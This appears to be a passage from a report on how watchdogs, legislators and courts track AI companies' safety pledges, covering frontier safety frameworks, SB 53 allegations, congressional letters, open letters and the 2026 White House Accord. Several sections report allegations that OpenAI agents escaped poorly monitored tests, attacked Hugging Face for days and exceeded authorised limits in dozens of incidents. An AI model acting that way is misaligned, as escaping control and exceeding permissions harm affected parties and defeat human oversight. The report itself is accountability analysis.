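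Google DeepMind made a similar argument. In 2024 it said that if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release or take other precautions. In its 2025 revision it said that adopting the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers did the same, because some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry uses them. Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The Index's reviewers judged that Meta, too, had since retreated.

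Competition is enough to explain why these companies didn't want to keep their pledges. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone tracking the promises.

But competition doesn't fully explain why a company would rewrite a pledge in public instead of leaving the old one online and ignoring it. Tracking may have contributed by making a breach more embarrassing than a withdrawal. Staff may also have insisted that the company withdraw promises it no longer intended to keep. Karnofsky's account suggests that the pledge was distorting decisions inside Anthropic whether or not outsiders were watching.

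The other four companies with halting conditions appear in the same collection of frameworks. If they have kept those conditions, tracking alone probably did not cause the leaders to retreat. This is only a rough test, because a company well behind the frontier gives up little by promising to halt at a capability it doesn't expect to reach soon.

Watchdogs have tried to discourage companies from withdrawing promises by preserving the old wording. METR's *Published company policies* holds nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, so anyone can see what the company removed. Anthropic still seems to have faced little penalty for dropping the pledge. It did so between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, and its score fell by only 0.01, though its other work may have made up for the change. But if a company can withdraw its most important promise and its score on the leading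 scorecard barely changes, other companies have little reason to fear doing the same.

### When a broken promise can break the law

SB 53 gave companies a reason to choose more carefully which documents would bind them. On 30 December 2025, just before the law took effect, xAI (2025) updated its framework and declared that it complied with the law. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the legal document "significantly thinner" and says it defines tiers of risk without requiring particular safeguards for each.

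This roughly fits the theory of withdrawn promises, which predicts that companies will promise less when breaking a promise has worse consequences. Anthropic's lawyers may also have had an ordinary reason to keep a legal document short, and the company kept publishing the longer policy. But an auditor who checked Anthropic only against the compliance framework would learn little about whether it followed its stricter rules.

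The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act independently for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

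Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the apparent violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

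In September the Midas Project made its second and broader allegation, about the three OpenAI models without risk tiers. OpenAI, which is "confident" that it complies, told Nolan and Forlini that its new Frontier Governance Framework explains how its existing practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". If the new document merely describes the older Preparedness Framework in legal terms, OpenAI might argue in its defence that following the older one was enough. That argument would be hard to sustain for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess it.

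The possible fine is small compared with OpenAI's valuation, which Gallagher gives as $730 billion. The maximum would be $3 million if a court treated each of the three models as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each of the four missing tiers for each model. A finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law would probably do the company more harm than the fine, particularly with customers and courts.

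### What the Attorney General has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since subpoenaed OpenAI, but over the attack on Hugging Face and apparently not because of the missing tiers. That same week, at the end of September, he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026).

His lawsuit of 16 November also concerns that attack and similar incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other laws, so the lawsuit could still rely on SB 53. But the complaint's introduction is about agents escaping from badly monitored tests and doesn't mention risk tiers. The lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the Midas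 Project's allegations influenced the state.

Bonta's argument resembles a tracker's because it compares OpenAI's assurances with what allegedly happened. OpenAI said it tested models under strict control, but the complaint alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. An outside watchdog could have collected the assurances but could not have seen those policies.

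Even subpoenas have produced less than Bonta wanted. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### A report card on a negotiated agreement

OpenAI had also made promises directly to Bonta about how its nonprofit foundation would oversee the business. In return, he agreed in October 2025 not to oppose its restructuring. Some of the promises were intended to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", as he put it in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

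A year later, critics who had written to Bonta in May 2026 about the independence of OpenAI's board published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on that agreement. It concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements" for control by the nonprofit but not their intent. The agreement gave the foundation a year to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, bringing the number of such directors to two out of eleven.

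According to the report card, OpenAI took this step about six weeks before the deadline, so the company did what it had agreed to do. The report card still calls the step last-minute and suggests it was a publicity move after the Hugging Face attack. The criticism that two independent directors are too few may well be right, but it is a criticism of the agreement, and a tracker should keep it separate from whether OpenAI complied.

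The verdict on safety has a similar problem. According to its headline, OpenAI removed safety from its mission and "has dismantled safety teams since". According to the details below, OpenAI dissolved four teams over roughly two years. The agreement was only a year old, so OpenAI must have dissolved some of those teams before it.

The agreement also requires the foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee adequate staff and resources. The report card makes a weaker claim here, that OpenAI's record "suggests it might not" have done so. Unlike the number of directors on a board, a committee's staffing and its influence on managers are hard for outsiders to check, but Bonta could ask for the committee's budget and minutes.

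### The White House Accord's deadlines

Trackers will soon have another set of promises to check. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

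Unlike most of the promises made in 2023, these have dates, but some will be very easy to keep. Several of the companies already have safety teams and use outside testers. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI credit in July for working with a diverse range of testers. A company could rename an existing team, sign a contract with a firm it already uses and announce that it had met the deadline. Watchdogs could guard against this by recording now which teams and testers each company has, so they can tell in January what is new.

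The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first contracts may not specify what the auditors should check. Trackers should look for the auditor's name, what it can see inside the company, whether it will publish its findings and what happens if a company fails. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, warned before the Accord that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Bogen wanted companies to have a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

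Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the Accord. If they hire similar auditors on similar terms by the end of January, the Accord probably made little difference. If only the six signatories do, that would be better evidence that the Accord had an effect, although they may have signed because they already planned to hire auditors.

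## Published correspondence and document archives

People need to agree on what a company promised before they can check whether it kept the promise. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over four years it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A year later, five US senators asked whether it still planned to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. The senators' version is a much bigger promise. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and a million a few years later, 20% of the original chips would be only 2% of the later total.

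Archived correspondence can settle this kind of disagreement because, unlike a grade, it preserves the exact words and the date. It also shows which companies received a question and ignored it. Other people can quote it too. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, cited an open letter by current and former OpenAI employees in their own letter to the company. The companies' published answers to the AI Safety Index survey can serve the same purposes.

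### A senator and a nonprofit ask about the same promises

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counted 27 signatories and eight commitments in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which examined what became of the accord. The companies promised, for example, to develop ways to identify AI-generated content, to look for deceptive material on their platforms and to be open with the public about their work. But they gave no outsider the right to audit them and agreed on no measure of progress.

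Two requests for information followed. Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories' chief executives on 14 May 2024 and published replies from 19 companies on 7 August (Warner, 2024).

Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) says Warner had written to 24 companies, which makes the response rate 79%. The Brennan Center puts it at 85%. The difference probably comes from how they counted. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, replied on 8 August, a day too late for Warner's announcement. LinkedIn and GitHub signed the accord separately but belong to Microsoft, which answered for them. Adding those three raises the number of replies from 19 to 22. Warner's office contacted all but one of the 27 signatories, and 22 out of 26 is 85%.

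The replies contain some figures, mostly for spending or use. Google reported giving €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers. MeriTalk (2024) quotes TikTok's statement that more than 37 million creators had used its tool for labelling AI content. Neither figure measures whether voters saw fewer fakes. In OpenAI's four-page reply, Makanju (2024) wrote that the company's detector for AI-generated images had "high accuracy", but gave no error rate. She also wrote that ChatGPT sent people with voting questions to an official website, but did not say how many.

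When Senator Mark Warner released the replies, he said he found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how companies enforced their policies (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024).

The Brennan Center sent its own request on 18 December 2024, after the American election. It asked for replies by "Monday, January 16th", but 16 January 2025 was a Thursday, and the chip designer Arm wrote back to ask which day it meant. Twelve companies replied. ElevenLabs replied the same day, mostly by pointing to material it had already published. Google replied a day late. Amazon apologised for staff absences and replied on 28 January, twelve days after the deadline (Schrantz, 2025).

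The published emails vary a lot in how much new information they contain. Arm sent one paragraph about its work on standards for tracing the origin of digital content. Google wrote at length about its White House commitments, which the Brennan Center had also asked about, but on the elections accord it only linked to its existing progress update. Amazon described the tests and watermarks for its new Nova models.

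### How the Brennan Center scored the replies

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates each company's reply on each of the eight commitments as met, partly met, or not met. Analysts took companies' claims as true without checking them. A company that said nothing about a commitment got "not met", unless the commitment didn't apply to its business. Arm, for instance, wasn't expected to moderate election posts. About two thirds of the "not met" ratings were given because the company sent no reply at all.

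The analysts rated specific answers higher than vague ones. In a progress update for the accord's website, Google wrote that it supported media literacy efforts, and the analysts rated its commitment to public education as partly met. In its reply to Warner, Google gave the €25 million figure and described its election information panels, and the analysts rated the same commitment as met.

The Brennan Center scored the replies to Warner and to its own request separately, so we can compare what the same company told each of them. These are the first four companies in alphabetical order:

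| Company | Ratings for reply to Warner | Ratings for reply to the Brennan Center |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 4 met, 3 partly met, 1 not met | No reply |
| Amazon | 3 met, 3 partly met, 2 not met | 2 met, 2 partly met, 4 not met |
| Anthropic | 3 met, 4 partly met, 1 not met | No reply |
| Arm (four commitments apply) | 1 met, 2 partly met, 1 not met | 1 met, 1 partly met, 2 not met |

Senator Warner got more replies than the Brennan Center, and fuller ones. Companies have obvious reasons to take more care in answering a committee chairman, who can call hearings and write laws, than a nonprofit. But the two requests also differed in other ways. The Brennan Center told companies that it already had their replies to Warner and would use them in its evaluation, so a company with nothing to add could reasonably write little. It also wrote just before Christmas, and it sent Amazon's and Arm's requests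 to a general press address. Warner wrote to chief executives six months before the election and had almost three months to follow up. For a fair comparison, a senator and a nonprofit would have to send the same questions at the same time to companies chosen at random.

The later request did produce some new information. Amazon's ratings for marking AI-generated content and for testing its models both rose from "partly met" to "met".

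Neither archive led to the audits or binding rules that the Brennan Center wanted. On 16 March 2026 Warner wrote to 17 companies about the coming midterm elections, in what his office called a continuation of the 2024 effort (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Nine of the 17 had answered him before (counting TikTok's American company as TikTok), so he can now compare their answers. But Warner (2026) still described voluntary efforts like the accord, together with a patchwork of state laws, as "some of the only meaningful interventions" available.

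### Letters from Congress to OpenAI

On 22 July 2024, U.S. senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked twelve questions, including about the company's computing resources, and requested answers by 13 August. They relied heavily on press reports about OpenAI's safety practices and its contracts with staff.

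Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. NDTV (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would not enforce agreements that stopped current and former employees from criticising it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. OpenAI had already changed its earlier policy after journalists exposed it, so the reply mainly gave the senators written confirmation of the new position.

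The senators had less success with a question about shares. OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so its employees have often depended on company-organised sales to turn their shares into cash. The senators asked OpenAI to remove any terms that could punish critics, such as a power to exclude them from these sales. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity (shares an employee had already earned). That didn't address the question, because a former employee could keep the shares and still be unable to sell them. Anyone can see this gap by comparing the two letters, but a short news report could easily give the impression that OpenAI had agreed.

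Grassley (2024), another senator, asked for assurances, copies of OpenAI's revised employment agreements, and the number of times its employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. A company can refuse to provide such documents and figures, but it can't satisfy the request with a general statement about its values.

Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in on 10 August 2026, and the company replied on 31 August. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for and had pointed him to a conference talk, a blog post and outside reports. He listed nine sets of questions that remained open, including how often in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits.

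A single member of Congress like Casar can't compel an answer, but California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas. He seems to have got a fuller answer to a similar question, if OpenAI did acknowledge more than 80 incidents to investigators, as his complaint alleges. Regulators can still use Casar's list to decide what to ask for, though nothing shows that California did.

Casar had set a new deadline of 15 September. The *OpenAI Report Card* links to a news story from the following day about OpenAI disclosing further safety incidents. He may have influenced the disclosure, but California had announced its own investigation by then, which probably worried OpenAI more.

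### Questions that almost nobody answered

AI Lab Watch had far less leverage than Congress. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran it, sent questions to several AI companies. He asked Meta whether any level of risk would make it stop releasing its model weights, and Anthropic whether it still felt bound by its earlier statements about not advancing the frontier of AI. After a week he published most of the questions. Only one person had replied, in a personal capacity and without answering any of them.

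This silence is weak evidence that the companies had something to hide. Stein-Perlman said he hadn't tried hard to get answers, and he never managed to reach Microsoft. One reader pointed out that any company would consult its lawyers before answering some of the questions in writing, and that this takes longer than a week.

Publishing the questions appears to have drawn a better response than sending them. After they were published, an Anthropic employee responded with corrections and two facts that had not been public, and AI Lab Watch raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. Most of the questions for Anthropic remained unanswered, and no other company had sent substantive corrections by then.

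It was also unclear whether companies had promised to give Britain's AI Safety Institute their models before release. The press had reported that they had, but Stein-Perlman suspected the reports were mistaken. A signed text published by the companies would have settled the question.

### The OpenAI Files

Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released The OpenAI Files on 18 June 2025. According to *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year. The result was an interactive site of more than 50 pages. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says it drew on over 200 sources, including accounts from dozens of former employees.

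Despite its name, the OpenAI Files site was mostly a compilation rather than a leak. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that the media had already reported much of its content. The sources included court complaints, open letters, news articles and social media posts. Gathering them in one place makes patterns easier to see and saves time for reporters and legislators' staff, but it gives sceptical readers little new reason to believe any single accusation.

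OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. The two groups wanted OpenAI to keep its limits on investors' profits, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight. They addressed the launch statement largely to lawmakers and regulators. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring.

It is hard to credit the Files with those conditions. In May, a month before the Files came out, OpenAI had already abandoned its plan to separate the business from the nonprofit. Many other groups were lobbying the same officials. One of them, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, describes itself as a driving force behind California's investigation and OpenAI's change of plan, though it has an interest in claiming credit.

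### What Musk v. Altman made public

A lawsuit can produce private messages and testimony under oath, which The OpenAI Files mostly lacked. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose and profiting from it. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

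Some of the testimony confirmed what journalists had reported for years. Former directors said they had removed Altman in 2023 over concerns about his honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Brockman disclosed that he held stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites a court filing that put Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies doing business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

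Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (WMOT, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Musk's accusations are true.

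Others had started using the evidence before the verdict. On 6 May, EyesOnOpenAI asked Attorney General Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition said text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives raised questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the board was independent enough.

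Two days later the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest. Its chairman, James Comer, asked for a briefing and for documents going back to 2015, both by 22 May. He cited Brockman's disclosure from that week's testimony, but he took it from a Reuters report and cited no trial exhibits. His most detailed example came from a *Wall Street Journal* article of 16 April, before the trial. It reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had personally invested $375 million. The deal would have increased Helion's value more than sixfold.

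On 12 May ten state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings closely when the company sold shares to the public. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). In their letter, they also accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The attorneys general did not open an investigation themselves.

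Officials responded within days, but mostly by asking for information or asking another official to act. It is hard to find any change at OpenAI that followed. In July it added two directors who sit on both the nonprofit and business boards, the kind of overlap EyesOnOpenAI had complained about in May. If OpenAI's stock market filings describe Altman's investments in detail, the attorneys general may deserve some credit, but securities law requires companies to disclose many such dealings anyway.

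Other investigations soon followed, but they can't all be attributed to the trial. The June inquiry by 42 states is about advertising, user data and minors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) explains.

### Quotation, context and authenticity

An accurate quotation from an archive can still mislead readers if it leaves out context. When OpenAI told the senators that its 20% computing promise had always covered safety work across the company, one critic called this gaslighting and quoted the start of the 2023 announcement, where OpenAI introduced a new safety team and the 20% in the same sentence. Further down, OpenAI had said that it expected many teams to contribute. The critic later added a clarification. OpenAI's account was still not quite accurate, because in 2023 it had promised the computing power for controlling AI much smarter than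 people, which is narrower than "AI safety".

Publishing both sides of an exchange helps prevent readers from misinterpreting a company's reply. If the Brennan Center had released only the companies' answers, Google's remark that "you already have our latest update" would have looked evasive. Because it also published its requests, readers can see that it asked companies what they had done but also listed the statements it already had.

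Trial evidence has a different bias, because each side's lawyers choose documents that help them win. Musk also had a commercial reason to damage OpenAI, since he had founded a rival, xAI, before suing. A few weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked California and Delaware to investigate him for anti-competitive behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). OpenAI also used subpoenas in the case to demand documents from some of its critics. But OpenAI could answer Musk's documents with its own, a right that someone accused in a watchdog's archive doesn't have. Its lawyers argued that Musk had supported creating a for-profit business.

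Readers also need to know that a document is genuine. Warner's office put the companies' replies on a Senate website, and either side in a trial can challenge a document it thinks is forged. Casar's letter links to OpenAI's August reply only as a file on Google Drive, which its owner could delete. Archivists can guard against deletion by keeping their own copy, and they can publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. A genuine letter can still contain false claims, and the Brennan Center's ratings depend on the companies having told the truth.

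When documents rely on the same source, one piece of evidence can look like several. The *OpenAI Report Card* mentions the House investigation and the attorneys general's letter to show that others are also concerned about Altman's investments. But Comer had relied largely on the *Wall Street Journal*, and the attorneys general may have drawn on the same reporting.

Companies may also leave fewer records for future archives to collect. The *Journal* reported that some OpenAI employees who were uneasy about the Helion proposal avoided a Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried their messages might end up in court.

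## What happened after the main open letters

Warner and the Brennan Center mostly wanted information from the companies they wrote to. The signers of the best-known open letters about AI have asked for much more, such as the end of a military contract or a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

### Google staff against Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a US military programme that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned over the contract.

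Within two months, Google gave the signers much of what they wanted, but not all of it. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. But Google completed the existing contract, and Pichai said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

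The Maven letter is probably the clearest success among open letters about AI, partly because complying cost Google little. The contract was initially worth at most about $15 million, according to press reports. Internal emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year, but even that was only about 0.2% of Google's 2017 revenue. Losing AI researchers to rivals could easily have cost more. We can't tell what the letter would have achieved without the resignations and the press coverage.

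The Pentagon carried on with Maven using other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though the organisers had to remove some false signatures.

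No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter. Outsiders couldn't check what else the company was training. Musk was setting up xAI, which released a chatbot that November. By March 2024, both Google and Anthropic had models that beat the original GPT-4 on many tests.

Governments did more than the companies, though none imposed a moratorium. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023. In October President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest training runs, and in November Britain held the Bletchley summit. The letter's influence is easiest to trace in Brussels. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied with their own letter. They found some of the original's language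 alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they asked for a global summit on AI. Britain then organised one, but it had many reasons of its own for doing so.

### A right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes their argument that because AI companies share little about risks and governments oversee the companies poorly, staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". But confidentiality agreements stopped many staff from speaking.

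The signers asked AI companies to agree to four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They would support open criticism, and they would not retaliate against anyone who went public after other channels had failed. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* put the demand for protection from retaliation first.

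OpenAI did not adopt the four principles as a set. It had already started releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements the month before the letter, after journalists exposed the agreements, so the letter did not prompt that change. In October 2024 it published a policy on how staff can raise concerns, which came closer to what the signers wanted.

Legislators also took up the subject. Warren and Trahan cited the open letter when they wrote to OpenAI in August 2024, and Senator Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. More than a year after the open letter, California passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers but does not give employees the right to warn the public, the boldest of the four demands.

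### A late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025. It published the model card about three weeks later and a fuller version at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter to Google DeepMind accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter.

The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing future safety reports, and to say which governments and outside groups had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It did not provide the definition or the timetable they had asked for.

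Google did publish a model card with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, that November. It may have been responding to the parliamentarians, but it had also signed an EU code of practice that included reporting duties. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think without a new model card, which suggests it still decided for itself when a change was large enough to need one.

### The statement against superintelligence

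In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Prince Harry, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

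The statement was not addressed to anyone in particular, and no government introduced a ban in the following year. A ban would have needed both agreement between rival countries and a way to tell when a company was close to building the banned technology. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump was still dismissing fears of extinction outright in September 2026.

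### Two letters in July 2026

The companies and their employees sent Washington different messages that summer. On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which defends open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, modify and run. Fortune (2026) reported 25 corporate signers at launch. The often-quoted figure of 235 comes from *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), written nine days later. By 3 August the total was above 270.

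The companies admitted that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. They argued against prohibiting such models, because defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and because relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to fund computing power for startups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

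Anthropic didn't sign. According to Willison, the company responded three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but did want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* calls the goal a "verifiable brake" on AI development.

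Pacing the Frontier had 1,134 signers on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. The named signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

These are impressive numbers, but most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count that Andrew Trask made on launch day using staff numbers from LinkedIn:

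| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The low shares don't mean that everyone else disagreed. Many employees may not have seen the letter in its first hours, and LinkedIn's totals include staff outside research.

The signers asked only for the means to slow down later, though headlines often described the letter as a call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks this restraint won over people who considered an immediate slowdown premature. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence could destroy humanity, complained that the wording was "softpedaling". The phrase "emerging risks", for instance, could cover anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of civilisation.

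OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the open-weights letter, while some of their own senior staff signed the other letter. Someone could support both, since a government could develop ways to pace new research and leave existing open models alone. But Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the two camps as holding "competing theories of danger". One fears that a few companies will control AI, and the other that powerful capabilities will spread before anyone can contain them.

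### What followed in Washington and at the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter almost immediately. Meta declined to comment and Google did not reply in time for publication, according to a CNN report carried by ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei went further and said Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He promised outside evaluators access inside the company and asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman said OpenAI would match him. Musk also agreed, although Mowshowitz had noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing from the July signers.

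President Trump was much less receptive. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Stanciuc and Duster, 2026) reported that two days after Amodei's announcement, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. In late September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as almost alone in wanting AI development to accelerate without government ground rules.

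Four days later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the one-page document "deliberately light-touch". The accord provides for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called the agreement only "a start".

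The Accord overlaps with the employees' request, because any system for pacing AI would need outsiders who can see what companies are building. But the employees had asked for an international effort to develop ways of slowing all frontier AI development, whereas the Accord covers how American companies check themselves.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, took up the idea more directly, opening a report on automated AI research with the employees' letter. The report's 23 recommendations include using the US government's talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. People who want to build the tools the signers requested can now work from a more detailed plan, whether or not the government adopts it.

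### Why the order of events does not establish cause

Employees wrote in July, chief executives called for a slowdown in September, and by the end of that month the companies had signed an agreement at the White House. There are several problems with treating this sequence as a success story.

The government was already intervening over frontier models before the employees' letter appeared. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concerns a voluntary system for reviewing these models, which supports an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. The White House had still not published the framework by 9 September. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), which appeared twelve days before the employees' letter, reports that fears about cyberattacks had pushed officials into improvised regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable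 and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The companies behind the open-weights letter were probably reacting to that regulation, as Willison suggests.

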